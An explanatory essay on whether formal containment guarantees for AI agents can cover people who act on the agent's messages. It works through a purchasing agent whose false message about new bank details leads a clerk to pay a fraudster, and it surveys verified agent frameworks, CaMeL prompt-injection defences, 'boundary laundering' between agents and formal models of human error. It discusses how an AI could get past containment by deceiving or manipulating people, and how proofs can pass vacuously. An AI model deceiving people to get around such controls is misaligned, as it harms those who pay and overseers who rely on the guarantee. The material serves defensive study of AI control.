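# Can a containment guarantee for an AI cover the people it deals with?

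## What does a containment guarantee claim, and who stands at its boundary?

AI containment means running an AI system behind barriers that limit what it can do to the outside world. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) use the word for barriers that would let researchers test a possibly dangerous AI while keeping it from breaking into other computers or falsifying the tests. Most such barriers are not guaranteed to hold. A sandbox, a restricted environment for running untrusted code, makes escape harder, but critical vulnerabilities had been found within the previous two years in every major sandboxing product the three authors examined.

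A containment guarantee is a claim that, under listed assumptions, a system cannot cause a stated class of effects, whatever the AI does. If the claim is true, it stays true when someone swaps in a more capable model or a badly trained one. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) compare such a guarantee to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity when active control fails.

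The strongest containment claims concern software. But many AI systems write to people, and people move money, install programs and forward emails. A human-mediated effect is one that a person produces by acting on what an AI communicated. It is not obvious that a guarantee about software has any bearing on such effects.

### The four parts of the claim

Suppose a company uses a language model to handle its purchasing correspondence. The software lets the model do only two things: read invoices, and write to one accounts clerk and twelve approved suppliers. The engineers have a proof that it cannot issue a payment.

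Their claim starts from a list of excluded effects, which here contains only payments. Moon and Varshney proved a claim of this type for a small agentic framework (the layer of software that turns a model's outputs into actions). For the method in general, they have in mind a longer list that includes unauthorised network traffic, theft of the model's own weights, irreversible financial actions, destruction of files and tampering with monitoring equipment. The claim doesn't cover effects that are off the list, so the purchasing agent can still send a supplier an insulting letter.

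A containment guarantee has to hold for every behaviour the AI could produce, whereas a tester can report only on the behaviours she tried. The usual method is havoc semantics, in which the verifier treats the AI as a procedure with no contents that may return any output of its permitted type, and the proof must hold for each such output. For the purchasing agent, the proof must cover every message it could write, including false or manipulative ones, so nobody has to predict which message the model will produce.

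The boundary separates what the guarantee models and constrains from what it treats as the outside world. These engineers drew theirs around the software. Two kinds of event cross it, reading an invoice and sending a message. The bank, the clerk and the suppliers are all outside it. Because the boundary is there, "payment" in the proof means an instruction that the software sends to the bank.

The guarantee's most important assumption is effect exclusivity, which means that every external effect of the AI passes through the modelled interface. If an overlooked network connection lets the model reach the bank directly, the proof is still mathematically valid, but it no longer describes the company's system. Moon and Varshney also have to trust the proof-checking software and the written policy, and they leave faults in the operating system and hardware to other safeguards.

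In symbols, let $B$ be the set of behaviours open to the AI, $X$ the excluded effects, and $E(b)$ the effects that the model of the system records when the AI behaves as $b$. The guarantee is then

$$\text{if the assumptions hold, then } E(b) \cap X = \varnothing \ \text{ for every } b \in B.$$

The claim is strong because it covers every $b$. Most of the difficulty in applying it to people comes from defining $E$, because someone has to decide which consequences of a message to include.

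### Confinement, the reference monitor and complete mediation

The goal of confining a program no matter what it tries is much older than language models. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on his private data and fears that the program will pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson wanted a method that would work on an arbitrary program. A confined program could not leak the data, though it might fail to do its job or get caught trying to escape.

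Lampson listed the leaks he could think of. A program could write a file for its owner to collect later. It could vary how heavily it used the machine, so that another program observing the system's speed could pick up a message. It could also hide information in the bill for its services, since the owner must get a copy. He estimated that suitably restricting the bill's format would cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits. Eliminating it would require the customer to determine what the bill contains, as in a purchase-order system, where the vendor can still turn the order down. Lampson doubted that anyone had a rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system, so his guarantee too rested on the assumption that his list was complete.

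Lampson also distinguished at the outset between two ways a service can injure its customer, by leaking information and by failing to perform as advertised. He took up only leaking. He reasoned that a customer with wrong output at least has evidence he can use to claim restitution, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign. For bad output, he saw no general technical remedy short of certifying the program. Confinement therefore leaves open the path from the program to its caller, so a perfectly confined program can still return a ruinous answer that the caller acts on. This matters a good deal for systems that write to people.

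A year before Lampson's note, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described a mechanism that modern guarantees still resemble. The study was written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The threat was a malicious user who was allowed on the system but wrote a program to reach data he was not allowed to see. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism that implements it must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely.

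Those demands conflict. On one Honeywell machine of the time, a hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but this check was not always invoked. It lapsed while most of the operating system was running, including when the system was working on a user's behalf. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor would fix this, but the monitor would then contain 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, which Anderson judged far too many for anyone to analyse completely.

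In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder called the demand for constant checking the principle of complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. In an AI system, the mediator does this checking. Every action must pass through it, and it can refuse any action. In the purchasing example, the mediator is the program that receives each of the model's requests and allows only permitted reads and messages to one of thirteen addresses.

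A mediator of this sort can enforce only properties it can check from actions, their arguments and the state of the system, without judging what a message means to its reader. These properties are called boundary-enforceable. For example, the mediator can check whether an email is going to an approved address, but not whether the email is true. Moon and Varshney deliberately exclude truthfulness, non-deception and non-manipulation from their guarantee.

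### Where the early designers put the people

The founders of computer security considered people as well as software. A task force that the Pentagon's research agency organised in 1967 concluded, in the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, that security needed physical, personnel and administrative measures in addition to software safeguards. Weissman, in *Security Controls in the ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System*, likewise called security a total system problem that included personnel, but he concentrated on the monitor software because the hardware was a standard IBM machine and communications security was already an established field. Anderson assumed that the system would always identify every user correctly and that somebody would handle physical security.

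Under this division of labour, software people proved things about software, and other people handled the rest with locks, clearances and penalties. Saltzer and Schroeder described where the two meet in their discussion of "putting strings on information", which means keeping some control over information after the system has released it to someone. Their example is a tax adviser who needs a client's income figures and must not pass them on to a firm that prepares mailing lists. A "Top Secret" stamp also restricts what the recipient may do with information, under threat of severe penalties. Few computer systems could impose such restrictions, and their mechanisms were incomplete. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that focusing narrowly on protection mechanisms, "especially those logically impossible to defeat", could create false confidence in the system as a whole.

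In that arrangement the guards and clerks were among the safeguards, and an untrusted program had few ways to influence them. A language model with a mail account can write to such people all day. Babcock and colleagues therefore treat people as part of the containment problem. They expect a sufficiently capable AI to try to manipulate the researchers who test it, and they worry about messages that reach distant third parties or untrained staff, who may not realize that plugging something in matters. They take some comfort that only a very small number of people need to deal with such an AI directly, so a laboratory can screen and train them. A company cannot screen and train the staff of twelve suppliers.

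### Operators, users, recipients and bystanders

In these discussions, "the human" can mean several people with different powers. An operator runs the system and can change its permissions, so an AI that persuades an operator can get the boundary moved. A user gives the AI its tasks. A recipient is anyone who receives its messages, and may have powers that the engineers withheld from the AI, such as the accounts clerk's power to make payments. A bystander has none of these roles but still bears the consequences, such as a supplier's employee whose wages are late because an invoice went unpaid. One person can have more than one role, and people change roles without noticing. If the clerk forwards the agent's email to a colleague at the bank, that colleague becomes a recipient who isn't on the list of thirteen.

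There are also at least three things that someone might mean by saying that a guarantee "includes" the clerk.

The clerk might be a constrained component inside the boundary. The guarantee then relies on a rule about her conduct, such as changing a supplier's bank details only after telephoning the supplier on a number already on file. It can cover the payments she makes, provided she follows the rule. Lampson required that any program called by a confined program be either trusted or confined itself. Applied to the clerk, this requirement would oblige the company either to vouch for her or to restrict what she can do. Whether a person can be a component in a similar sense is a separate question.

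The clerk might instead be the channel at the boundary. Each message to her is then an event that the mediator can refuse, count, record or force into a fixed form. The guarantee covers only what reaches her, so someone who says it includes the clerk may just mean that the system logs her mail.

The clerk might instead be part of the environment, in which case the guarantee has to hold whatever she does. The claim that the software issues no payment easily meets this condition if she has no way to change the software. But she could send a payment to the wrong account by mistake even with the agent switched off, so the guarantee cannot rule out such payments.

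### The changed bank details

The purchasing agent sends the clerk a message saying that a supplier has changed banks and giving the new account number. The mediator checks the request and allows it because the action is a message and the address is on the list. The clerk updates the supplier's record and pays the next invoice from the company's banking system under her own name. The account does not belong to the supplier, so the company loses the money.

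The software guarantee held because the agent's software never issued a payment. The proof covered every email the model could have written, including this one. It applies whether the model set out to deceive the clerk, misread a genuine invoice or copied the number from a forged one.

This could be a failure of containment or an effect outside what the engineers had promised. The case for the second view is that they stated an excluded effect, drew a boundary and kept their word. Lampson's distinction between bad performance and escape fits this view, since the agent performed badly but did not escape. The clerk has the email as evidence, although it is of limited use once the money can't be recovered. Moon and Varshney state explicitly that a verified framework is not a complete safety solution and that someone has to combine it with other methods.

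On the other side, the company excluded payments to stop the AI from sending its money to the wrong place, not to control which program contacts the bank. The AI still did this by sending a message to someone with the power to pay. This fits the view of Babcock and colleagues that an AI that gets its way by influencing people has got past the barriers, just like one that exploits a software bug.

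The two sides can agree on all the facts and the whole proof and still disagree about whether the effect exclusivity assumption was true. If the clerk's payment counts as an external effect of the AI, then one of the AI's effects did not pass through the interface as a payment. In that case, the assumption was false from the day the company connected the agent to her inbox, and the guarantee never applied to this system. If the payment counts as the clerk's own act, the assumption was true and the guarantee held throughout, but it was irrelevant to the loss.

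## What does a proof about the software establish, and what does it leave out?

Whether the company's guarantee ever applied to its purchasing agent depends on what this kind of proof establishes about messages. Moon and Varshney believe their proof is the first deductive verification of an agentic framework, meaning that a proof checker confirmed every step.

### How the proof works

Moon and Varshney wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Under havoc semantics, the proof must hold for every value of a type called Action, which lists what the AI can ask the framework to do. For the purchasing agent, an Action would be either reading an invoice or sending text to an address. The model can write a paragraph demanding a payment, but the parser between the model and the framework can pass on only a read or a send.

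The framework itself is a state machine. In state $s$ the AI issues an action $a$, and the framework emits a boundary event $e$ and moves to a new state $s'$:

$$s \xrightarrow[a]{\;e\;} s'.$$

A boundary event is the model's record of something crossing the boundary, such as "message sent to the clerk". Every action must have a result in every state, so a refused action produces an event with no effect. A policy is a yes-or-no test on a single step, written $\Pi(s,a,e,s')$. The purchasing agent's policy might accept a step only if its event is an invoice read, a message to one of the thirteen addresses, or nothing.

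Moon and Varshney describe the framework twice. The abstract model is a small machine that makes the safety rule easy to state and prove. The concrete model follows the framework's dispatch loop, the code that takes each action and carries it out. A refinement proof connects them by pairing states of one machine with states of the other, and events with events. It has to show three things:

- Both machines start in paired states.
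- Whenever the machines are in paired states and the concrete one takes a step, the abstract one can take a step on the same action, with a paired event, and the two end in paired states again.
- If the abstract step passes the abstract policy $\Pi_M$, then the concrete step passes the concrete policy $\Pi_I$.

The proof matches everything the concrete machine can do to something the abstract machine allows, though the concrete machine may do less.

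The soundness theorem needs one more assumption, that the abstract machine passes its policy at every step under every possible sequence of actions. It then follows that

$$\Pi_I(s_i, a_i, e_i, s_{i+1}) \ \text{ holds for every step } i \text{ and every sequence of actions } a_0, a_1, a_2, \dots$$

This is because every run of the concrete machine has a matching abstract run with exactly the AI's choices. The two machines start in matching states, and each concrete step corresponds to an abstract step with the same action. The abstract machine is safe for all action sequences, so every step of the abstract run satisfies the abstract policy. The third part of the refinement extends this result to the concrete machine. The argument assumes nothing about how the AI chose its actions.

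The safety claim lies in the assumption about the abstract machine. Refinement prevents engineers from proving something about a toy model and shipping something else. Dafny checks both, but both concern models. Moon and Varshney extend the result to the deployed system with a corollary that assumes effect exclusivity, meaning that every external effect of the running software is represented by an event in the model. If that holds, all those effects obey the policy. Dafny can't check effect exclusivity, because doing so requires comparing a model with a real machine.

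A verified deployment can therefore still go wrong. Dafny rejects a broken refinement proof, but it won't detect an effect that bypasses the modelled events or a policy that fails to capture what its authors wanted.

### The PocketFlow test

Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, a minimal framework that represents an agent's work as a graph of steps and uses the AI's latest action to choose the next step. They verified an interface with four kinds of action and proved three policies for it. The agent may read files only inside one configured folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps. None of these policies concerns people. The tool policy checks only whether a tool is on the list, so if the purchasing agent ran on PocketFlow with an email tool, someone would have to write and prove the rule about thirteen addresses separately.

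Proofs like this have usually required a great deal of expert labour. Moon and Varshney had language models draft the specification, the models of the framework and the refinement proof, then used Dafny to accept or reject the result. Because a specification can pass by requiring nothing, they added three tests before the final check. The draft must parse and type-check within thirty seconds. A copy of the proof must fail when its central invariant is emptied of content, and another must fail when a language model inserts a plausible error.

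They ran this pipeline on two small workflows, a file-reading agent and a document-retrieval agent, for four runs in all. In one mode, they hid the framework's code from the model that wrote the safety property, so that it could not just describe what the code already did. In the other, the model saw the code. Every path through the workflows passed the three tests, and Dafny accepted every final proof in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path.

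One of the accepted proofs placed no restriction on which documents the retrieval agent could open. Opening a document is that agent's sensitive action, and the document has to be on an approved list. The specification template had a field for tool calls but none for documents. With the code hidden, the model entered each opened document in the tool-call field, so the approved-list rule still applied. With the code in view, the model treated documents as distinct from tool calls and left the field empty. The rule that every recorded tool call must be on the list was then true because there were no recorded calls, and all three tests passed. Moon and Varshney call this silent abstention and conclude that their tests are necessary but not sufficient.

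Four runs are enough to show that the method can work on a small interface. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that they still need to find out whether it scales to frameworks with dozens of action types. The proof also doesn't cover the running program, which Dafny compiles from the verified code into Python. They only tested this program, giving it a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. The model leaves out timing, concurrency and side channels.

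### Why a check on actions cannot judge a message

Even a better-designed policy would not let the proof cover truthfulness, non-deception or non-manipulation. Moon and Varshney leave all three to methods that work on the model's outputs.

The policy test depends only on $s$, $a$, $e$ and $s'$. Suppose a supplier's email announces a new bank account, and the agent passes the news to the clerk. The supplier may really have changed banks, or a fraudster may have sent the email. The email, the agent's message, the event and the software's records can be identical in both cases. The test must then give the same verdict in both, so it either lets the false message through or stops the true one.

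The engineers could add a register of suppliers' accounts to the software's state. The policy could then require every account number in a message to match the register, which would be a boundary-enforceable property. This rule would have stopped the message that cost the company its money. It would also stop every honest notice that a supplier's account number had changed, and the agent could get around it by telling the clerk to use the number in the supplier's letter. At this company the clerk would update the register, so it would be only as accurate as the clerk's entries.

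Deception and manipulation are even harder for a proof to cover, because they depend on minds as well as facts. Whether a message deceives depends on what the sender believes and what the reader will conclude from it, but havoc semantics models the AI without beliefs. Whether a message manipulates depends on how the particular reader responds, for example how a clerk handles an urgent request late on a Friday, and even a true message can manipulate.

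### Tracking where the data came from

Another approach is to check where the data in an action came from, as well as the action itself. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, a system that does this to defend against prompt injection. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a document or email, and a model that was only supposed to read the text obeys them.

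*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL as dividing the work between two models. One sees the user's request but none of the untrusted text, and writes a short program to carry out the request. The other reads the untrusted text but has no tools, and can only return values such as a name or an amount. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy allows or denies the call based on the tool, its arguments and their labels.

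Suppose a supplier emails the purchasing agent and asks for a rival's latest quote. Both suppliers are on the address list, so a mediator that checks only addresses would allow the reply. CaMeL could block it, because the quote's label would not include the supplier asking for it among the permitted readers.

The usual test for such defences is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection within its threat model (the attacks it is meant to stop) succeeded. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a completion rate of 67%.

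Reruns by developers of competing systems found a much larger drop in completed tasks. In the adapted rerun that *SecureClaw* (2026) reports, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when nobody was attacking. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran the banking tasks with two models. The models completed 67% and 71% of the tasks without CaMeL's policies, and 37.5% each with them. Competitors' results deserve some caution, but both reruns found that strict policies block a lot of legitimate work. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the perfect security scores come from attacks fixed in advance, and that an attacker who studies the defence and adapts to it is a harder test.

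Garby and colleagues recount that two injections succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark counted the quotation as a successful attack. In the other, the user had asked the agent to make a payment as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's developers put this case outside their threat model. Garby and colleagues' own agent failed in two of 1,296 attacked runs, both involving this same kind of payment. Blocking these attacks would mean never letting a file direct a payment, even when the user asks for that, as this user had. Garby and colleagues see such cases as the semantic limit of defences that track information flow.

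That limit applies to the changed bank details, where a person makes the payment. CaMeL's developers also exclude a wider class of attack, in which the planted text changes only what the agent writes. Narisetty and colleagues note that a poisoned document can still produce a misleading summary or an instruction addressed to the user, and that the developers explicitly do not aim to prevent this. Tallam and Miller give the example of a line in a PDF that asks for the file to be sent to an outside address. The agent repeats the line in its summary, and a reader might act on it.

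CaMeL's protection against the message to the clerk depends on where the account number came from. If the agent copied it from a forged invoice, its label records an outside source, and a policy could block such numbers. But the policy would also block genuine notices, which carry the same label, and much else that the company wants the agent to report. If the planning model made the number up and wrote it into its program, the label might give no warning. Nikolaou and colleagues, who use CaMeL's threat model, treat values written directly into the plan as trusted. That makes sense when the attacker is a stranger who plants text in emails, but it doesn't protect against a deceptive planner. Moon and Varshney's proof covers any action, so it doesn't require trusting the planner.

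The labels also stop at the clerk's inbox. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' sample rules forbids any payment whose recipient or amount derives from untrusted data, and it would have blocked this payment if the agent had made it. But the clerk types the digits into a banking system that receives no labels.

### Later versions, and what happens between agents

CaMeL has no theorem comparable to Moon and Varshney's. Its developers called formalisation a crucial direction for further work, and Garby and colleagues found leaks that a proof would have exposed. For example, CaMeL raises a variable's secrecy label only on the branch a program takes, so a program can reveal a secret by skipping an assignment. Their replacement is a small programming language with machine-checked theorems about its interpreter. The theorems establish, roughly, that data cannot influence results its label puts off limits,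 except through whether the program finishes. A program can override the integrity side of this protection by explicitly endorsing untrusted data, which is how both of their agent's failures happened.

Nikolaou and colleagues kept CaMeL and added a check on the whole plan before any tool runs. The check can require, for instance, that an approval come before an irreversible step. For the purchasing agent, such a rule could require a confirmation step before any message about new bank details, but it could not establish that whoever confirmed them did so carefully. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the approach to agents that operate a computer.

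The follow-up most relevant to messages to people studies software agents that write to one another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave each of several agents its own CaMeL and had a coordinating agent delegate work to the others. One agent fetched planted text from a database and treated it as data. The coordinator did the same and put a summary of it in a message to a third agent. But the third agent treats whatever the coordinator sends as its user's instructions, so it followed the planted text as a trusted order. The system as a whole had no guarantee, even though each agent's own guarantee held. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, and they prove that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, every hierarchy of two or more such agents with an untrusted data source is vulnerable to it.

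Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and in 0.2% when each agent had its own. The attacks that still succeeded all used boundary laundering. A guarantee has to hold in every case, so even one such success refutes it, although 0.2% is a very good result for most practical purposes. A repair called multi-CaMeL lowered the rate to 0.0%. It sends untrusted values through a separate channel, and the receiving agent's planner never sees their contents.

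Peters-Gill and colleagues studied only software, but the clerk is in much the same position as the third agent. A stranger's email reaches her as a message from her own company's purchasing system, and she may well trust it as she would trust a colleague. Multi-CaMeL's repair wouldn't work for her, because it relies on a program passing along a value without its planner reading it, and she can't judge or enter a new account number without seeing it. Even if the company marked the number as unverified, she would still decide how much weight to give the mark.

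### Does "send message" satisfy effect exclusivity?

Moon and Varshney word their effect exclusivity assumption in more than one way, and the difference matters for messages to people. They first require that the interface mediate every external effect "available to the agent" and that a modelled boundary event represent it. The corollary refers to external effects "of the deployed runtime", meaning the running software.

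The wording about the deployed runtime fits the view that the clerk's payment is her own act. On that view, the software's effect is an email leaving the server. A modelled event represents that effect, so the assumption can hold. Moon and Varshney almost certainly intend this reading, since they place resistance to persuasion outside the method's scope. Under this reading, engineers can also audit the software by listing its network connections, files and tools and checking that each one goes through the interface.

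Effects "available to the agent" can also include the payment, in the ordinary sense that a manager can get an invoice paid by telling someone to pay it. On this reading the assumption fails, because no modelled event represents a payment. Moon and Varshney write that "an agent that cannot issue an action cannot succeed at it", which would be wrong at this company.

Their warning about interface design supports this broader reading. They say that if a framework offers the AI a generic command shell, the guarantee restricts the AI no more than the shell does, because one permitted action can then do almost anything. A free-text message to a clerk who can make payments is a little like a shell command. The main difference is that the clerk can refuse or phone to check.

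Effect exclusivity still holds if the payment is treated as passing through the interface in the form of a message. The event "message sent to the clerk" then has to represent whatever she does because of it, so a policy that permits every message to the clerk also permits the resulting payments and no longer matches what the company wanted. The engineers could still prove that the software's record contains no unauthorised payment. That would be true for much the same reason as the retrieval agent's empty rule, because no payment of any kind could appear in the record.

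Another compromise is to count only the later actions that the AI was trying to bring about, but this requires knowing its aims. The clerk's payment to a fraudster would count if the AI was trying to cause it, and her resignation over a rude email would not. People assign responsibility to one another in a similar way. However, the AI in Moon and Varshney's proof has no aims, and finding out a real model's aims means examining the model, which their guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary. Counting every consequence, intended or not, avoids that problem but makes the assumption false for almost any system whose messages people act on.

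When an agent writes to people, engineers can check the guarantee without studying the model only if they interpret it as a claim about the running software. The resulting theorem is about emails leaving a server. To prove anything about the payment, they would have to add a step to the state machine in which the clerk reads the message and does something, and then specify what she might do.

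## Can people be components of a system with a guarantee?

Engineers can add a step performed by a person to the state machine. The mathematics is the same whether a component is called "clerk" or "parser". The hard part is deciding how to model what the clerk does after she reads a message. The engineers can allow her any action, assume she follows a rule, or assign her some probability of error. Each choice produces a coherent claim, but the company gets a very different guarantee from each.

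Security researchers have included people in their models for about twenty years. According to Viganò's *Formal Methods for Socio-technical Security* (2022), Jesse Walker coined the term "ceremony" for the interaction between a user and computing devices, and Carl Ellison brought it into computer security. A protocol specifies the messages that computers exchange, and a ceremony adds whatever the protocol's designers left out, including people, screens, conversations and physical objects that carry data. When someone logs in to a bank, for example, the ceremony includes reading a code from her phone and typing it into her computer.

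### If the clerk might do anything

The most cautious option is to treat the clerk as Moon and Varshney treat the AI. Havoc semantics then applies to both of them, so the AI may send any permitted message and the clerk may respond with anything in her power. Let $P$ be the set of effects she is able to bring about and $X$ the excluded effects. The guarantee extends to her only if

$$P \cap X = \varnothing.$$

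The clerk at the purchasing company can pay any account, so the condition fails if $X$ contains payments to fraudsters. The engineers can restore a guarantee only by reducing her powers or by excluding fewer outcomes.

Suppose the bank pays only accounts on a register that the clerk cannot edit, and never pays out more than £20,000 a day on her instructions. The company can claim that whatever the AI writes and whatever the clerk does, her login cannot send money to an unregistered account or send more than £20,000 in a day. The false message about new bank details would no longer lead her to pay the fraudster. But she could still pay the wrong registered supplier £20,000 every day for a month.

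Basin, Radomirović and Schmid (2016), in *Modeling Human Errors in Security Protocols*, proved results of this kind about protocols that identify a person to a server. Their "untrained human" can send anything he knows to anyone and accept anything he receives, so he may blindly follow an attacker's instructions. They gave him a computer that the attacker controls and a personal device that the attacker does not. They used Tamarin, an automated prover, to compare six phone-based protocols. For comparison, they modelled an infallible human, who always follows the protocol.

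Some security properties hold even for an untrained human. Three of the protocols guarantee to the server that the right person took part recently, because he has to read a fresh code from his device and type it in. A fourth, Phoolproof, can also protect the content of his message. He enters the message on the trusted device, which signs it, and the attacker can't forge the signature, so if the server accepts a message as his, he sent it. None of the other five protocols achieves this with an untrained human. No protocol can keep what he knows secret, because the attacker can just ask him for it.

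However, Phoolproof's guarantee does not protect him from persuasion. If an attacker talks him into entering a payment to a fraudster, the theorem still holds, because the server receives an order that he did send. A bank could use the same design to be certain that the clerk sent a payment order, but this would not have helped with the changed bank details, because she did send it.

Models of insider threats also allow for a person misusing legitimate powers. *Modeling and verification of insider threats using logical analysis* (Kammüller and Probst, 2015) presents one built in Isabelle, a program for writing and checking proofs, and combines it with sociological explanations of why employees turn on their organisations. The paper tests the model on two known patterns of insider attack, the Entitled Independent and the Ambitious Leader.

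*Applying the Isabelle Insider Framework to Airplane Security* (Kammüller and Kerber, 2020) extended the model to Germanwings Flight 9525. In 2015 the copilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and crashed the plane, killing all 150 people on board. In the model, policies specify which actions people may take, based on conditions such as their roles and credentials. Kammüller and Kerber looked for a path from an acceptable starting state to a crash. When they found one, they identified extra assumptions that would rule out the attack on every path.

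The cockpit door shows how limiting one person's powers can increase another's. Airlines reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Crew outside could still open the door with an emergency code if nobody inside responded for thirty seconds. But a hijacker might force a crew member to enter the code, so pilots could override it and disable the keypad for five minutes. The copilot used this override against the captain. Airlines then banned pilots from being alone in the cockpit, but dropped the rule in 2017.

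A two-person rule is useful only if the engineers assume something about the second person. Suppose a colleague has to countersign the clerk's payments. If havoc semantics covers both of them, both may sign anything, so the second signature adds nothing to the proof. The register of accounts has the same problem. Whoever maintains it may take calls from the clerk, so the AI can influence that person through the clerk. If the maintainer might do anything, the register gives no protection. If the engineers assume nothing about anyone at the company, the guarantee has to hold for everything those people could do together, which usually includes emptying the company's account.

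The guarantee about the software has the same weakness. Moon and Varshney have to trust the written policy, but an operator whose actions are unrestricted could replace it. So a guarantee about software that people can modify already depends on a promise about at least one person.

### If the clerk keeps a contract

Engineers can instead describe the clerk with a contract, which states what she may do in each situation. The result is an assume-guarantee claim, a promise about the system that holds only if she keeps the contract.

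Let $M$ be the set of messages that the mediator lets through, and let $C(m,h)$ be the effects that the contract allows the clerk to cause when she reads message $m$ after history $h$. The engineers have to check that

$$C(m,h) \cap X = \varnothing \quad \text{for every } m \in M \text{ and every history } h.$$

If the clerk keeps the contract for all those messages and histories, she causes no excluded effect. The software proof covers every action the AI takes, so the two results together cover the AI and the clerk. The argument isn't circular, because the software proof assumes nothing about the clerk except that she cannot modify the software.

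Suppose the clerk has her full payment powers and can edit the register herself. Her contract says she pays only accounts on the register, and changes a supplier's account only after calling the supplier on a number already on file and getting confirmation. The company can then claim that, if she keeps this contract, every payment goes to an account that was on the original register or was confirmed by someone answering the number on file. When the false message arrives, she calls the supplier, learns that it hasn't changed banks and leaves the register alone.

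She can also keep the contract and pay a fraudster. In March the agent tells her that a supplier has a new telephone number, and she updates the file. In April it gives her a new bank account. She calls the number on file, the fraudster confirms the account, and she pays. The guarantee holds, but it covered only whether somebody would confirm the account. The engineers can add a rule about changing telephone numbers, but only if they anticipate the problem.

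Older security models also depended on contracts, though not always under that name. In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed a formal model for computers that hold information at several levels of secrecy. *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* describes such systems, where some information may be classified above some users' clearances. In Bell and LaPadula's model, a program may not read a file above its own level. Ordinary programs also may not copy what they read into a file at a lower level, which stops a malicious program from leaking its user's secrets to people without clearance.

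A cleared user can still read a secret off the screen and repeat it over the phone. The model has no rule against this because the government relied on background checks and the threat of punishment to prevent it. In effect, the model puts hard limits on untrusted programs but assumes a contract for cleared people.

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, makes such contracts explicit. A product's security claims come with a list of assumptions about its environment. A common one is that administrators are competent, are not hostile and follow the instructions. Evaluators accept these assumptions without testing them. If a buyer's administrators are careless, the product may still have its certificate, but the evaluation is then weak evidence that the buyer is safe.

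A security clearance is some evidence that an employee won't sell secrets, but much weaker evidence about what an honest employee will do when the company's own system sends her a plausible but false message.

Basin and colleagues studied more specific contracts. Their "rule-based human" does not know the protocol but never breaks certain simple rules. They formalised four:

- Never send a certain kind of information to anyone.
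- Send it only to one named recipient, over a confidential channel.
- Never accept a certain kind of information from anyone else.
- Always compare a received item with the version already known.

They then checked which rules would make each protocol secure. In MP-Auth, for example, a person enters a bank transaction on a computer that an attacker may control. The person's trusted device displays the transaction the bank received, and the person presses OK to approve it. An untrained human may press OK without reading the display and approve the attacker's transaction.

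Basin and colleagues replaced the OK button with a fresh code that the user must read from the display and type in, which made him look at the right screen. Tamarin still found an attack, because he could copy the code and ignore the transaction displayed beside it. The protocol became secure only when he also followed the comparison rule, checking the displayed transaction against the one he had written down.

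The rule against accepting certain information suits the clerk better than the comparison rule, which doesn't work here because a supplier's new account number is supposed to differ from the old one. Basin and colleagues give the example of links to software updates, which people should ignore, using the program's own update mechanism instead. The clerk could likewise refuse to take account numbers or telephone numbers from the agent's messages and get them only through a separate company procedure.

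The rule-based human never misapplies a rule. Viganò argues that real people are neither perfectly honest processes nor attackers, and that their mistakes can cause security failures even with no attacker present. He and Sempreboni defined four ways a person can depart from a ceremony: skipping an action, adding one, replacing a message, and neglecting an internal check. Their tool, X-Men, generates versions of a ceremony with these mistakes, adjusts the other participants to match, and passes each version to Tamarin.

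If Tamarin proves one of these versions secure, the guarantee also covers that mistake. If Tamarin runs out of time, the analysts have no proof, although Viganò regards a long search that finds no attack as some reassurance. *Modelling human threats in security ceremonies* similarly checks combinations of human threats to find those that leave the security properties intact.

The purchasing company could use these methods to work out which parts of the clerk's contract matter. Forgetting to record a telephone call might put no money at risk, but skipping the call could send a payment to a fraudster. The company could then drop record-keeping from the contract and focus on making sure she calls.

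### If the clerk sometimes makes mistakes

The company may prefer to admit that the clerk will sometimes break her contract. Let $\varepsilon$ be an upper bound on the probability that she breaks it in response to a message, whatever the message says and whatever has happened before. Over $n$ messages,

$$\Pr(\text{at least one breach}) \le n\varepsilon.$$

This holds even if her mistakes are not independent. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand and the agent can send her at most 200 messages a year. The company can then claim that the probability of paying any unconfirmed account that year is at most 20%. If it can also limit the loss from each breach to £20,000, its expected annual loss from breaches is at most £4,000.

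This claim resembles a guarantee because it bounds the harm even when the clerk makes mistakes. But $\varepsilon$ must cover the worst message, and companies usually measure an average.

For example, suppose that one ordinary message in a thousand is of a type that always makes the clerk skip the telephone call, and that she never skips it otherwise. If $\varepsilon(m)$ is her failure probability for message $m$, and $D$ is the usual distribution of messages, then

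$$\mathbb{E}_{m \sim D}[\varepsilon(m)] = 0.001, \qquad \max_m \varepsilon(m) = 1.$$

She breaks the contract about once in every thousand ordinary messages, but an AI that sends the dangerous type gets her to break it on the first attempt.

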